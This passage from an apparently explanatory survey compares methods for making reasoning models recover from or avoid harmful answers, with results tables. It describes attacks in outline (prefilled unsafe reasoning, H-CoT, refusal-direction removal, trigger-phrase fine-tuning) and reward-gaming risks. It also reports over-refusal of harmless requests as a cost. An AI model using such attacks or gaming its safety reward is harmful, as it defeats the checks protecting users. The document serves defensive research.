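Bad starts are useful because they make rewards vary within a group. Suppose the reward is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for a harmful one, and the model answers harmfully 1% of the time. All 16 answers will be safe in about 85% of groups ($0.99^{16}$), and those groups provide no training signal. If a bad start raises the failure rate to 30%, only about 0.3% of groups are entirely safe ($0.7^{16}$). Supplied reasoning thus restores practice that reinforcement learning no longer provides once a model reliably refuses. As with safety recovery examples, the model sees the supplied text only as context and isn't trained to write it.

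### RECAP's results

The training set had 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that sound dangerous, and 3,000 mathematics problems without supplied reasoning. The reward on harmful requests was a graded safety score from IBM's Granite Guardian. The table shows results for DeepSeek Llama 8B. WildJailbreak and Fortress are collections of disguised harmful requests. The XSTest column gives the share of questions the model answered helpfully.

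| Training | StrongREJECT, safe | StrongREJECT with unsafe reasoning supplied, safe | WildJailbreak, safe | Fortress, safe | XSTest, helpful | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 45.1% | 24.4% | 60.8% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| SFT on the same prompts | 73.5% | 57.5% | 71.6% | 74.3% | 80.0% | 81.9% |
| Reset token | 84.4% | 67.5% | 74.0% | 78.5% | 75.0% | 82.2% |
| DAPO alone | 96.8% | 79.2% | 72.9% | 68.9% | 78.0% | 82.2% |
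| RECAP | 99.7% | 98.7% | 88.8% | 86.8% | 91.9% | 83.6% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning (DAPO alone) already made the model safe on plain requests. RECAP's main contributions were nearly eliminating harmful answers after unsafe reasoning and cutting them by more than half on both sets of disguised requests, even though those tests supplied no reasoning. DeepSeek Qwen 14B showed the same pattern, giving safe answers after unsafe reasoning 98.1% of the time with RECAP and 80.5% with DAPO alone. Three people re-scored 250 answers by hand and rated 92.8% of RECAP's as safe, against 82.0% of DAPO's. GPT-4o's figures for the same answers were within one percentage point of theirs.

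The gain in helpfulness is less certain. RECAP's 14-point lead over DAPO on XSTest depends on a DAPO model that refused unusually often. When the researchers left out the math problems and supplied bad reasoning only for harmful requests, DAPO scored 90.4% and RECAP 92.0%.

That second experiment also varied how many of the harmful requests came with unsafe reasoning. On WildJailbreak, the share of safe answers was 69.2% with none, 79.3% with half, 85.8% with three quarters and 80.4% with all. Peng and colleagues think that a model which always receives an unsafe start never learns to begin safely on its own. Supplying safe reasoning worked worse than supplying none, probably because the model could earn the reward just by continuing it.

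A model could do well on tests that supply an unsafe start by learning to spot where the supplied text ends. To check for this, the researchers recorded where the model first questioned its own reasoning after such a start. Only 31% of these moments came in the first quarter of the text the model wrote itself, and 12% came in the last quarter. On WildJailbreak, where the model wrote all of its own reasoning, the RECAP model reconsidered in 74.2% of cases, compared with 43.9% for DAPO alone. This is fairly good evidence of recovery, though a model can reconsider its reasoning and still continue with it.

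Replacing the entire reasoning with an unsafe text left 98.1% of the Llama model's answers safe. Telling the model to start over and inserting the unsafe text again, so that it appeared three times, left 97.4% safe. Peng and colleagues call these adaptive attacks, but they did not optimise the inserted texts against RECAP. Attacks through the request succeeded more often. CodeAttack, which disguises a request as a programming task, still got harmful answers 15% to 21% of the time, and GCG got them 12% of the time.

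### Why the reset token did worse

In the table above, the reset token made the model safer than it was without training, but after unsafe reasoning the model did worse than with DAPO alone. Unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain this result, because two of RECAP's researchers, Jianfeng Chi and Eric Smith, also worked on the original reset paper.

The comparison changes both the reset token and the training method, though. The reset model learned from fixed examples through SFT and DPO, while the other two learned from their own answers through reinforcement learning. SFT alone had hardly made chat models reset. Training a reset model with DAPO would show whether the token or the training method caused the reset model's poor results.

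### Self-ReSET: practice on the model's own failures

RECAP uses a fixed set of bad reasoning texts, so after a few hundred updates the model may fail in ways those texts don't cover. *Self-ReSET* (May 2026) instead collects the model's own failures during training and has it practise recovering from them.

1. The model writes reasoning and answers for a batch of 64 prompts, 16 times each.
2. A guard model, Qwen3Guard-Stream, reads each finished piece of reasoning and labels every token according to whether the text up to that point is safe. The labels "controversial" and "unsafe" both count as unsafe.
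3. Two unsafe labels in a row mark the reasoning as a failure.
4. The program cuts the reasoning at the first unsafe token and saves the request together with the text up to the cut.
5. The saved prefix goes into a store with room for 256. When the store is full, the oldest prefix drops out.
6. Later batches draw on the store first and use ordinary prompts only when it is empty. The model continues from the saved prefix, and the program rewards its answer.

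The reward is 1 if the answer is safe and does not refuse a harmless request, and 0 otherwise.

The cut in step 4 may be imprecise. If the labels run safe, unsafe, safe, safe, unsafe, unsafe, the last two mark a failure, but the paper's formula cuts at the second token because it has the earliest unsafe label. The two-in-a-row rule is meant to filter out isolated labels like that one. The code may handle this differently.

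The store also shifts training toward recovery practice when the model fails more often. A batch of ordinary prompts produces 1,024 pieces of reasoning. If a quarter of them fail, the store fills up and the next four batches or so consist entirely of recovery practice. If only 1% fail, the store gains about ten prefixes and training soon returns to ordinary prompts. To avoid feedback loops, reasoning that began from a saved prefix never enters the store.

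In one of the paper's examples, a user requests a puzzle in Italian whose solution explains how to fool a breathalyser. The trained model first calls the request "a bit concerning". Its reasoning then moves away from this concern, suggesting that the user might be a student, before the model writes that the wording looks like a trick and refuses.

Self-ReSET and RECAP both reward only the final answer. A model could therefore write dangerous instructions in its reasoning, refuse in its answer and still receive the full reward. That is acceptable only if the reasoning stays hidden, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its reasoning.

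### Results on three models

The researchers trained DeepSeek Qwen 7B, DeepSeek Llama 8B and Qwen3 8B on 3,000 prompts, half of them plainly harmful and half harmless. They compared Self-ReSET with DAPO alone, with their own version of RECAP, and with supervised fine-tuning on two datasets, STAR-1 and SafeChain. STAR-1 has about 1,000 harmful requests with carefully reasoned safe answers, plus 915 harmless ones. SafeChain has 40,000 examples of safe reasoning.

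Each cell lists results for the three models in the order above. HarmBench contains plainly harmful requests. The next column averages results over four sets of disguised requests (WildJailbreak, Fortress and two others).

| Training | HarmBench, safe (%) | Disguised requests, safe (%) | XSTest, answered (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 / 30.1 / 63.3 | 47.1 / 49.0 / 54.9 | 91.2 / 96.4 / 98.8 | 91.0 / 87.0 / 91.6 |
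| STAR-1 | 92.4 / 95.0 / 98.3 | 77.4 / 82.6 / 83.9 | 73.6 / 85.2 / 87.6 | 88.1 / 85.4 / 83.5 |
| SafeChain | 39.2 / 50.1 / 66.6 | 58.2 / 63.4 / 67.0 | 99.6 / 100 / 100 | 89.7 / 82.0 / 84.4 |
| DAPO alone | 86.1 / 97.3 / 89.0 | 74.9 / 86.3 / 81.6 | 95.2 / 91.2 / 98.5 | 91.2 / 87.5 / 91.7 |
| RECAP | 86.9 / 97.8 / 84.7 | 78.3 / 91.1 / 80.2 | 94.0 / 94.4 / 96.2 | 91.0 / 88.1 / 91.8 |
| Self-ReSET | 85.1 / 98.4 / 98.1 | 90.6 / 94.4 / 91.9 | 96.4 / 98.4 / 96.4 | 91.1 / 87.3 / 91.8 |

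Self-ReSET has no consistent advantage on plain requests, and on DeepSeek Qwen 7B it trails STAR-1 by 7 points. But STAR-1 also refuses many harmless questions. SafeChain answers nearly every harmless question, along with many harmful ones.

Self-ReSET's advantage over RECAP is on disguised requests, where it beats RECAP by 12 points on DeepSeek Qwen 7B and Qwen3 8B and by 3 on the Llama model. The researchers describe these attacks as unlike the training data. Their form is different, but the topics may overlap, because WildJailbreak supplied some of the plainly worded training prompts as well as one of the test sets.

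Self-ReSET seems to preserve mathematical ability without improving it. After training, all three models scored slightly higher on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, but two of them scored slightly lower on the 2025 AIME. STAR-1, by contrast, cut Qwen3 8B's score on the 2024 AIME from 60% to 46%.

These tests used Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o as judges, neither of which supervised the training. The original reset experiment used one classifier for both supervision and judging.

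### Longer prefixes and subtler failures

The researchers then prefilled unsafe reasoning of different lengths, taken from the models' own failures on WildJailbreak. The table shows the share of safe answers after 50 tokens of the unsafe reasoning and after all of it.

| Model | DAPO alone | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Qwen 7B | 31.3% → 11.5% | 38.9% → 14.5% | 74.8% → 39.7% |
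| DeepSeek Llama 8B | 52.8% → 22.0% | 72.4% → 40.7% | 82.1% → 63.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 56.6% → 40.6% | 60.4% → 40.6% | 87.7% → 81.1% |

Self-ReSET is far ahead of the other methods at both lengths. But the paper's claim of "stable recovery ability" at different depths holds only for Qwen3 8B. DeepSeek Qwen 7B recovered about three quarters of the time after 50 tokens but only two fifths of the time after the full reasoning.

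These figures are also much worse than the 98.7% RECAP's own paper reports after supplied reasoning, probably in large part because the requests differed. Peng and colleagues supplied bad reasoning about plainly worded requests, whereas these requests were disguised, and the disguise stayed in the context while the model tried to recover. Chat models trained to recover from harmful openings had the same weakness.

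A harder test used H-CoT, an attack that hides a harmful request inside reasoning that looks harmless and gradually becomes harmful. Self-ReSET did better than RECAP, but the attack still succeeded most of the time. With Self-ReSET, DeepSeek Qwen 7B answered safely 23.5% of the time and the Llama model 37%, compared with 2% and 10.5% with RECAP.

### Do a model's own failures teach more?

Fixed texts may miss a model's current failures, but they take little compute and developers can reuse them. Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on bad reasoning from either a Qwen or a Llama model, and the share of safe answers on WildJailbreak was almost the same, at 90.7% and 89.9% respectively. If training depended on text that resembled the model's own, the Qwen text should have had a larger advantage.

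Self-ReSET's higher scores are inconclusive because the comparison may understate RECAP's performance. RECAP's code was not yet public, so the Self-ReSET researchers wrote their own version, using Self-ReSET's yes-or-no reward instead of RECAP's graded one. When Peng and colleagues made the same change while training DeepSeek Llama 8B, safe answers fell from 88.8% to 82.2% on WildJailbreak and from 86.8% to 78.3% on Fortress. Those losses are larger than Self-ReSET's lead over RECAP on the same model, though Self-ReSET might also benefit from a graded reward. The amount of training may have favored RECAP and DAPO, which got six passes through the training prompts, while Self-ReSET got three.

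In the Self-ReSET experiments, as in the original RECAP experiments, DeepSeek Qwen 7B generated the bad reasoning used as RECAP's fixed prefixes. When the researchers trained that same model with RECAP, the prefixes were therefore its own text from before training. Self-ReSET had its largest lead over RECAP on this model and its smallest on the Llama model, for which the prefixes came from a different model family. If RECAP's weakness were that it uses another model's text, the lead should have been smallest on DeepSeek Qwen 7B.

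Something else must explain most of the gap on DeepSeek Qwen 7B. Self-ReSET keeps its prefixes up to date, but it also cuts them near the first sign of harm, whereas RECAP supplies up to 500 words. Self-ReSET may also give the model much more recovery practice. Any of these differences could matter, but only the first is about being on-policy.

The Self-ReSET researchers also argue that fixed prefixes help less as models become better at reasoning. Their evidence is that RECAP brought no improvement over DAPO on Qwen3 8B. But Peng and colleagues found improvements of about 10 points on both WildJailbreak and Fortress with the smaller Qwen3 4B, which was already a strong reasoner. The different reward or the reimplementation could explain the disagreement as easily as reasoning ability could.

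The prefix-length test probably favours Self-ReSET too, because its prefixes most likely came from the untrained models' failures, and early in training Self-ReSET trains on failures by almost the same model. The test's percentages are consistent with 131, 123 and 106 prefixes for the three models, and the untrained models would have failed on about 130, 128 and 110 of the 250 WildJailbreak requests. H-CoT is better evidence for the method because attackers wrote its reasoning, and Self-ReSET still performed best by a wide margin.

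A direct test would be to fill the store once with failures from the untrained model and never update it. If the results stayed the same, the method would not depend on fresh failures. On-policy practice remains a plausible explanation, since chat models also corrected their own mistakes much better after reinforcement learning with a critic than after SFT alone. But the published comparison is between two complete methods that differ in several ways.

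### When the guard model is wrong

Self-ReSET can train only on the failures that its guard model finds. The researchers tested the guard on 2,935 partial reasoning traces, treating GPT-4o's labels as correct. The guard matched those labels 65.7% of the time, missing 904 unsafe traces and wrongly flagging 104 safe ones. Of the traces it flagged, 94.2% were unsafe, and the researchers conclude that it "rarely produces false alarms".

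That conclusion depends on the mix of texts in the test. The published figures imply that about 2,590 of the texts were unsafe and only about 340 were safe. The guard therefore caught about 65% of the unsafe texts but also flagged about 30% of the safe ones. If $\pi$ is the share of texts that are unsafe, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{0.65\,\pi}{0.65\,\pi + 0.30\,(1-\pi)}.$$

This gives a precision of 94% when 88% of the texts are unsafe (as in the test), 68% when half are unsafe, and 35% when a fifth are. As training makes the model safer, a growing share of the store could therefore be false alarms. The real false-alarm rate may well be lower, because reasoning about plainly harmless requests should be easier to judge than the safe texts in this sample.

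A false alarm doesn't directly teach the model anything wrong, because the model continues from an acceptable prefix and the reward still depends on whether its answer is safe and helpful. But it takes the place of a real failure, and RECAP's experiment with safe prefixes suggests that too much training on such prefixes can make a model less safe.

Missed failures are probably more serious. Random misses only make the store fill more slowly, but if the guard consistently misses one kind of harm, the model gets no recovery practice on that kind. The model that supplies the reward should still catch the harmful answers that follow, but it is also from the Qwen3Guard family. If it misses the same kind of harm, training will reward those answers.

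Requiring five unsafe labels in a row instead of two didn't solve the problem, because it reduced false alarms from 104 to 81 but increased missed failures from 904 to 990. The researchers suggest replacing the guard with a detector that reads the trained model's hidden states, much as Any-Depth Alignment does.

### SAFER: a safety judgment before the answer

Base and chat models don't normally reason at length, but SAFER, which first appeared as *ERPO* (2025), trains them to reason about a request and judge whether it is safe before they answer. Its training examples include corrected misjudgments, to prepare the model for cases where its first assessment is wrong.

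A model with a reset token can discard a harmful answer only after starting it, whereas a model using SAFER judges the request first and can correct a mistaken judgment before the answer contains anything harmful. But SAFER requires a written judgment for every request, including harmless ones, while reset models hardly ever reset in ordinary conversation. The judgment also can't take the answer into account, and the answer may reveal harm that the request concealed.

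SAFER uses preference training as well as SFT, and *Self-ReSET* cites it as part of the evidence that SFT alone does little to teach models to recover. The corrections of wrong judgments matter most if an attacker can prefill the judgment. A model trained only on correct judgments would be unlikely to correct a prefilled statement that a dangerous request is safe.

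## Strengthening the first refusal instead

Recovery methods apply after a model has begun a harmful answer. Some researchers instead try to make the opening refusal more reliable, so that the model rarely needs to recover. When the model refuses at the start, the user sees no harmful text and the model wastes no tokens. The software can also display the answer as the model writes it, without the buffer that backtracking needs.

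A decision at the start is also easier to adjust. A model that can refuse at any token has hundreds of chances to interrupt a long harmless answer, so even a tiny false alarm rate per token adds up. If the model decides once per request, a developer has only one false alarm rate to measure and change.

At least one recovery method gets much of its benefit from preventing harmful starts. In Zhang and colleagues' reset experiment, about three fifths of the improvement on ordinary harmful requests remained when the model could hardly reset. But a decision to refuse at the start can be based only on the request, and it doesn't help if an attacker supplies the opening of the response.

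### A refusal decision in one token

*Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) describes a way for developers to adjust how readily a model refuses without retraining it. In the training data, every refusal begins with a special "refuse" token and every other answer with a "respond" token, so the model learns to choose between the two before it writes anything else. When a request arrives, the software inserts the refuse token if the model gives it a probability above a threshold that developers set.

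In one example, a user asks when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*. The model rejects the premise and explains that H. G. Wells wrote the book when the threshold is low, but replies that Orwell wrote it in 1952 when the threshold is high.

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that $p$ is the true probability that the model should refuse, that a missed refusal costs $m$ and that a needless one costs $f$. Refusing has the lower expected cost when

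$$p\,m > (1-p)\,f, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{f}{f+m}.$$

If a missed refusal is nine times as bad as a needless one, the threshold should be 10%. The model's probability may not match the true one, so Jain and colleagues try a range of thresholds.

They trained the Llama 3 8B base model on ordinary conversations and about 10,000 refusals from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should turn down. They tested it on 1,000 requests it should refuse and 379 it should answer. Raising or lowering the threshold changed the rates of correct and mistaken refusals, as intended. When the training data also included about 1,000 requests that resemble ones to refuse but should be answered, the model with the token had a better tradeoff between correct and mistaken refusals than a model trained without it.

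The method also works with a separate token for each reason to refuse, so a developer can suppress one kind of refusal and keep the rest, much as BSAFE does with its separate backtrack tokens. Safety is only one of the five categories in CoCoNot, which also covers incomplete questions and tasks the model cannot do. The results therefore show good control over refusals in general but are weak evidence of resistance to attack. A model that has learned to comply after the respond token will probably comply if an attacker prefills that token.

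Zhang and colleagues' logit bias on the reset token gives developers a control similar to the refusal threshold, but the bias acts at every position, while the threshold acts once, before the user has seen any of the response.

### Protecting the first five tokens

Later fine-tuning can undo an opening refusal, even if the new data is harmless. Qi and colleagues designed a training loss for companies that let customers fine-tune a safety-trained model. It limits how far the model can move from its original predictions, with much stricter limits on the first five tokens than on the rest. For a customer's request $x$ and example answer $y$, the loss is

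$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\sum_{t} \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log\frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right),$$

where $p_{\text{aligned}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before the customer's training. The constant $\beta_t$ sets the strictness of the limit at position $t$.

The effect is easiest to see in the size of each update. Let $\rho$ be the number of times more likely the customer's token has become since training began. The loss multiplies the ordinary fine-tuning update for that token by

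$$w_t = \frac{2}{1+\rho^{\beta_t}}.$$

At the start $\rho$ is 1, so the update has its normal size. As the token becomes more likely, the update shrinks, and it shrinks faster when $\beta_t$ is large.

| Position | $\beta_t$ | Update left once the token is ten times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| first token | 0.5 | 48% |
| second to fifth tokens | 2 | 2% |
| all later tokens | 0.1 | 89% |

The limit mainly restrains tokens that had a low probability under the original model. If a token started with a probability of 0.5, that probability can at most double, so at least 40% of the update would remain even at $\beta_t = 2$. A compliant opening to a dangerous request starts with a very low probability, so without the limit it would receive some of the largest updates.

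Qi and colleagues tested the loss on Llama-2-7B-Chat and on the version they trained with safety recovery examples. The harmful fine-tuning datasets were 100 harmful answers, 100 examples that teach the model to present itself as absolutely obedient, and a set that teaches it to comply only when a request contains a trigger phrase. The harmless ones covered summarising chats (Samsum), writing database queries and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Before this fine-tuning, the original model's attack success rate (ASR) was at most 1.7%.

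| Fine-tuning data | Original model, ordinary loss | Original model, constrained loss | Recovery-trained model, ordinary loss | Recovery-trained model, constrained loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 88.9% | 4.6% | 55.2% | 5.2% |
| Obedient identity | 79.5% | 8.1% | 53.9% | 3.0% |
| Trigger phrase (present) | 90.9% | 10.9% | 80.0% | 12.7% |
| Samsum | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 3.8% | 0.9% |
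| GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 0.3% |

The constrained loss greatly lowers the ASR after training on harmful answers, including for Google's Gemma 7B, where the ASR was 1.9% instead of 81.6%. The main drawback is that Llama-2 learned less mathematics, scoring 37.4% on GSM8K instead of 41.7%. Gemma's GSM8K score did not fall, and scores on the other two tasks hardly changed for either model.

Using one value of $\beta_t$ at every position worked less well on Llama-2. With $\beta_t = 0.1$ throughout, the ASR after training on harmful answers was 86.2%. With $\beta_t = 2$ throughout, the ASR was 0.5%, but the model could barely learn the customer's task and solved 2.1% of the GSM8K problems.

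### How much a gentle start contributes

Unlike the ordinary runs, the constrained runs in the table also used a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually over the first ten updates. Qi and colleagues separated the effects of the constraint and the warm-up in a further experiment on the original Llama-2 model.

| Fine-tuning data | Neither | Warm-up only | Constraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
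| Harmful answers | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Obedient identity | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| Samsum | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |

On Samsum, nearly all of the improvement comes from the warm-up, and the constraint does almost nothing without it. On harmful answers, most of the protection comes from the constraint, and the warm-up alone does not help. The paper's conclusion that the new loss is mainly responsible for the improvement therefore holds for harmful answers but not for Samsum.

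A likely reason is that fine-tuning on harmless data weakens safety almost at once. On Samsum, the ASR reached 22.1% after ten updates and only 25.5% after more than 600. Chat models tend to begin ordinary answers with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the answers in these datasets start directly. This mismatch causes large updates to the opening tokens, and Qi and colleagues suspect that these updates also disturb the model's refusals. The constraint alone cannot prevent this because it has no effect until the model has already changed.

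For customers with harmless data, a warm-up may therefore be enough. It also didn't reduce Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K, which was 41.6%. But a company that accepts data from strangers can't assume the data is harmless, so the constraint seems well worth losing a few points of accuracy.

### Whether recovery training lasts longer

Safety recovery examples protected Llama-2 well against harmless fine-tuning without any change to the loss. After training on Samsum, the ASR was 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original model. The examples helped much less against harmful data, which still raised the ASR to between 53.9% and 80.0%. Combining them with the constrained loss gave the best results on harmless data, but did slightly worse than the constrained loss alone on two of the three harmful datasets.

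All of these tests used plain requests with no harmful opening, so they show that the model still refused, but not that it could still recover from a harmful opening. This may explain why Zhang and colleagues, who did supply one, found that recovery training quickly lost its effect even under harmless fine-tuning.

Sel and colleagues' results support this distinction. When they protected only the opening tokens during harmful fine-tuning, their model still refused most plain harmful requests but usually gave a harmful answer after a harmful prefix.

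### Refusals that turn harmful

A model can also start with a refusal and then give a harmful answer. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) found this in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a programming model from Alibaba, after they fine-tuned it on 300 harmful cybersecurity examples. They sent it 110 harmful requests and grouped the requests by the probability the model assigned to a refusal opening.

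| Initial refusal probability | Requests | Answers that turned harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.6 | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| 0.6–0.9 | 68 | 52 (76%) |
| 0.9–1.0 | 32 | 22 (69%) |

A stronger preference for refusing at the start helped only slightly. Even in the group with the strongest preference, more than two thirds of the answers became harmful. A keyword search for "sorry" would have counted many of these harmful answers as safe.

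This is surprising because even base models usually continue a refusal once somebody has written its first words for them. Fine-tuning on harmful answers seems to weaken that habit. The chance of a complete refusal is

$$P(\text{complete refusal}) = P(\text{refusal opening}) \times P(\text{refusal continues} \mid \text{refusal opening}),$$

and in this model the second factor had collapsed while the first was still fairly high. The experiment covers one model after deliberately harmful training, so it does not show that ordinary chat models often do this. It does show that protecting the opening may not be enough when a customer's data is harmful.

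The model could apparently still recognise harm. Tian and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of three models, before and after another round of harmful fine-tuning. After the fine-tuning, the classifiers still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, even though the models complied with at least 97% of the harmful requests in one of the tests.

### Training the whole refusal

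SafeHold, their remedy, adds two safety terms to every update during a customer's fine-tuning. The company prepares eight harmful requests $x_1,\ldots,x_8$ and one standard refusal $r$ that is $|r|$ tokens long. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{customer}} + \frac{0.6}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i)\,\|\,p_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x_i)\big) - \frac{1}{8|r|}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sum_{t=1}^{|r|}\log p_\theta(r_t \mid x_i, r_{<t}).$$

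The KL divergence term keeps the model's predictions for the first token close to those of the original model. The last term is ordinary supervised training on the full refusal. In normal safety training, practice at finishing refusals adds little because the model can already do it. The practice matters here because the customer's data is destroying that ability.

The main experiment fine-tuned five models on 300 general harmful examples and tested them with requests for harmful code.

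| Safety terms used in training | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 95.1% |
| First-token predictions only | 71.9% |
| First-token predictions and the first word of the refusal | 61.7% |
| Full refusal only | 43.3% |
| First-token predictions and full refusal (SafeHold) | 23.1% |

Extending the training from the first token of the refusal to all of it lowers the ASR by almost 39 percentage points, which is good evidence that the later tokens need protection too. The final 23.1% is far from safe, but the models' average ASR on these requests was already 52.0% before the fine-tuning. LiSA, the best of five rival defences, had an ASR of 47.4%. Tian and colleagues counted an answer as an attack success if it scored at least 3 out of 5 for harmfulness, whereas Qi's team counted only a 5, so the two teams' figures aren't comparable.

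With SafeHold, the models refused 2.7% of the harmless questions in XSTest, slightly fewer than the original models. They also passed 48.4% of programming tests, compared with 42.0% before any fine-tuning. Training on harmful text and refusals seems unlikely to make a model better at programming, so the format of its answers may have changed in a way that suits the tests.

The results depend heavily on the weight given to the refusal. Halving it raises the average ASR from 23.1% to about 49%, and doubling it raises the average to about 38%. If the researchers chose the weight using these same benchmarks, SafeHold would probably do worse on a new model.

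### Deciding before the reply

With ShallowDefend, the model starts every turn of a conversation with a short passage that assesses what the user really wants and then gives a decision ("comply" or "refuse"). It writes the reply after that. Ma and colleagues argue that if the first few tokens determine the rest of the answer, developers should use them for an explicit decision. SAFER also has the model judge a request before answering, but ShallowDefend's decision is a fixed word that a simple rule can check.

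The assessment was designed for attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages, each of which looks innocent. By the last message, a helpful opening seems natural. Writing the assessment first gives the model a chance to consider the whole conversation before it commits to that opening.

Training uses GRPO on equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations and rewards only the last turn. The rule that checks the decision also requires a reply, because otherwise a model could earn the reward by writing only "refuse". When a judge scores the reply instead, the model may also choose to redirect the user to something safe.

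The table gives the average share of safe answers on five sets of multi-turn attacks, and the share on the hardest set, which people wrote by hand. XSB, like XSTest, contains harmless requests that sound dangerous. For each model, the table includes the best rival method, which Ma and colleagues trained on the same data.

| Model and training | Safe, average | Safe, human-written attacks | XSTest refused | XSB refused |
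|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, X-Boundary | 86.3% | 52.0% | 16.8% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rule reward | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, judge reward | 92.9% | 71.1% | 21.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, MUSE-D | 85.7% | 61.5% | 20.4% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, rule reward | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% | 56.8% |
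| Qwen3 8B, judge reward | 87.6% | 63.1% | 16.8% | 42.6% |

Both versions are much safer than the original models, and the rule does about as well as the judge with far less compute. On Llama, most of the gain comes from training, because the instructions alone raised the share of safe answers to 66.3% at most. On Qwen, the instructions alone produced more than half of the total gain, raising the share to as much as 71.8%.

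The loss in helpfulness seems too large to call modest, as the paper does. With the rule-based reward, both models refuse more than half of the harmless requests in XSB, and Qwen refuses them at more than three times its original rate. Models using the rival methods also refuse many of these requests, so the problem isn't specific to ShallowDefend. But it still weakens the argument that early decisions are easy to calibrate.

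The decision line matters more for safety than the assessment. When the researchers removed only the decision line, safety fell on every test, and on the human-written attacks it fell below that of the original model. Removing the assessment reduced safety less but made the model refuse more harmless requests.

The decision also gives attackers an obvious target. Ma and colleagues found that overwriting it can make the reply either safer or less safe, although training makes the reply somewhat safer even when the decision is wrong. Their attacks were fixed conversations, and they acknowledge that an attacker who adapts to the model's answers could do better.

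### Building backup refusal mechanisms

An opening refusal can also fail inside the model. Earlier research found that refusal depends largely on one direction in the model's hidden states. A simple way to estimate it is to subtract the average hidden state on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. If $d$ is the resulting direction, the software can remove it from any hidden state $h$ by computing

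$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot d}{\|d\|^2}\,d.$$

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) removed this direction from four chat models, and all four became much more willing to answer harmful requests. Six attacks that work through the request also weakened the signal along this direction, by up to 83%. Coalson and Hong call these models "fail-open" because one failure is enough to let harmful answers through. A fail-closed model would continue to refuse after such a failure.

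Their training has ten rounds:

1. Search for a direction that the current model relies on to refuse.
2. Remove that direction, and all those found in earlier rounds, from every layer and token position.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests while these directions are missing, and to stay close to its original predictions on harmless requests with nothing removed.

Each round forces the model to find another way to refuse. The refusals in the training data are the model's own, and they start at the first token, so the method strengthens the opening refusal without adding harmful prefixes.

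Coalson and Hong compared it with other defences on five models and six attacks. LAT disturbs the model's hidden states to provoke harmful answers and trains the model to resist. DeepRefusal removes one refusal direction at random layers and positions, and also trains on harmful openings. The figures are averages over the five models.

| Training | ASR | XSTest answered | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
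| None | 28.4% | 92.4% | 6.6 |
| Safety recovery examples | 11.1% | 58.8% | 4.9 |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 59.6% | 5.8 |
| LAT | 2.1% | 61.2% | 5.9 |
| Fail-closed training | 1.6% | 79.6% | 6.3 |

Fewer attacks succeed after fail-closed training than after LAT, but the difference is not statistically significant. Models given fail-closed training answer far more harmless XSTest questions than those trained with LAT, though this may be partly because their training data included 200 other XSTest questions. The advantage also varies by model. Llama 2 7B answered only 46% of the questions after fail-closed training, down from 72% before.

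The result for safety recovery examples depends heavily on one model, Gemma 2 9B, which still had an ASR of 39.6% after that training. Without that model, the averages are 4.0% for safety recovery examples and 0.9% for fail-closed training, a much smaller gap. Fail-closed training was also least effective on Gemma 2 9B, where an attack that scrambles the word order of the request succeeded 21.5% of the time.

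To check that the backups work, the researchers removed all ten directions from the trained Llama 3 8B. The ASR rose only from 0% to 1%. It rose to 97% in a variant trained with only the newest direction removed in each round, so training evidently has to remove the earlier ones too. However, the tenth round trains the model with all ten directions removed, so the 1% mainly confirms that the training worked as intended, and an attacker would not have to suppress the same ten.

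### Combining early refusal with recovery

Early refusal and recovery both cause false alarms, and a developer will tolerate only so many in total. A developer who has already accepted that a model will refuse half of the requests in XSB can't also accept a mechanism that interrupts many of the rest. If the two are used together, though, each could be less strict. If the opening decision stops 90% of harmful answers and a later check stops 90% of the remainder, only 1% get through. The real figure would be higher, because a request that gets past the opening decision will often get past the later check too.

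ShallowDefend conflicts with recovery more directly. It works because the reply follows the decision, so a mistaken "comply" makes the model more likely to continue. Recovery training would have to teach the model to overrule its own decision. An outside check such as ADA-LP avoids this conflict because the model doesn't have to overrule itself. The software could run the check on replies after "comply" to catch harm that appears late, and on replies after "refuse" to catch refusals that turn harmful.

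Protecting both abilities during a customer's fine-tuning is harder. The constrained loss barely limits how the model changes after the fifth token, where recovery takes place, but a strict limit at every position would stop the model from learning the customer's task. Sel and colleagues' method can avoid this problem by protecting only the positions where the original model would probably backtrack. A company could combine it with the strict limits on the first five tokens.

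SafeHold's eight refusals all start immediately after the request. Starting some of them after the first part of a harmful answer, as in safety recovery examples, would be only a small change. Fail-closed training could also use such examples to train the model to recover while its main refusal directions are missing. DeepRefusal already does a limited version of this with a single direction.
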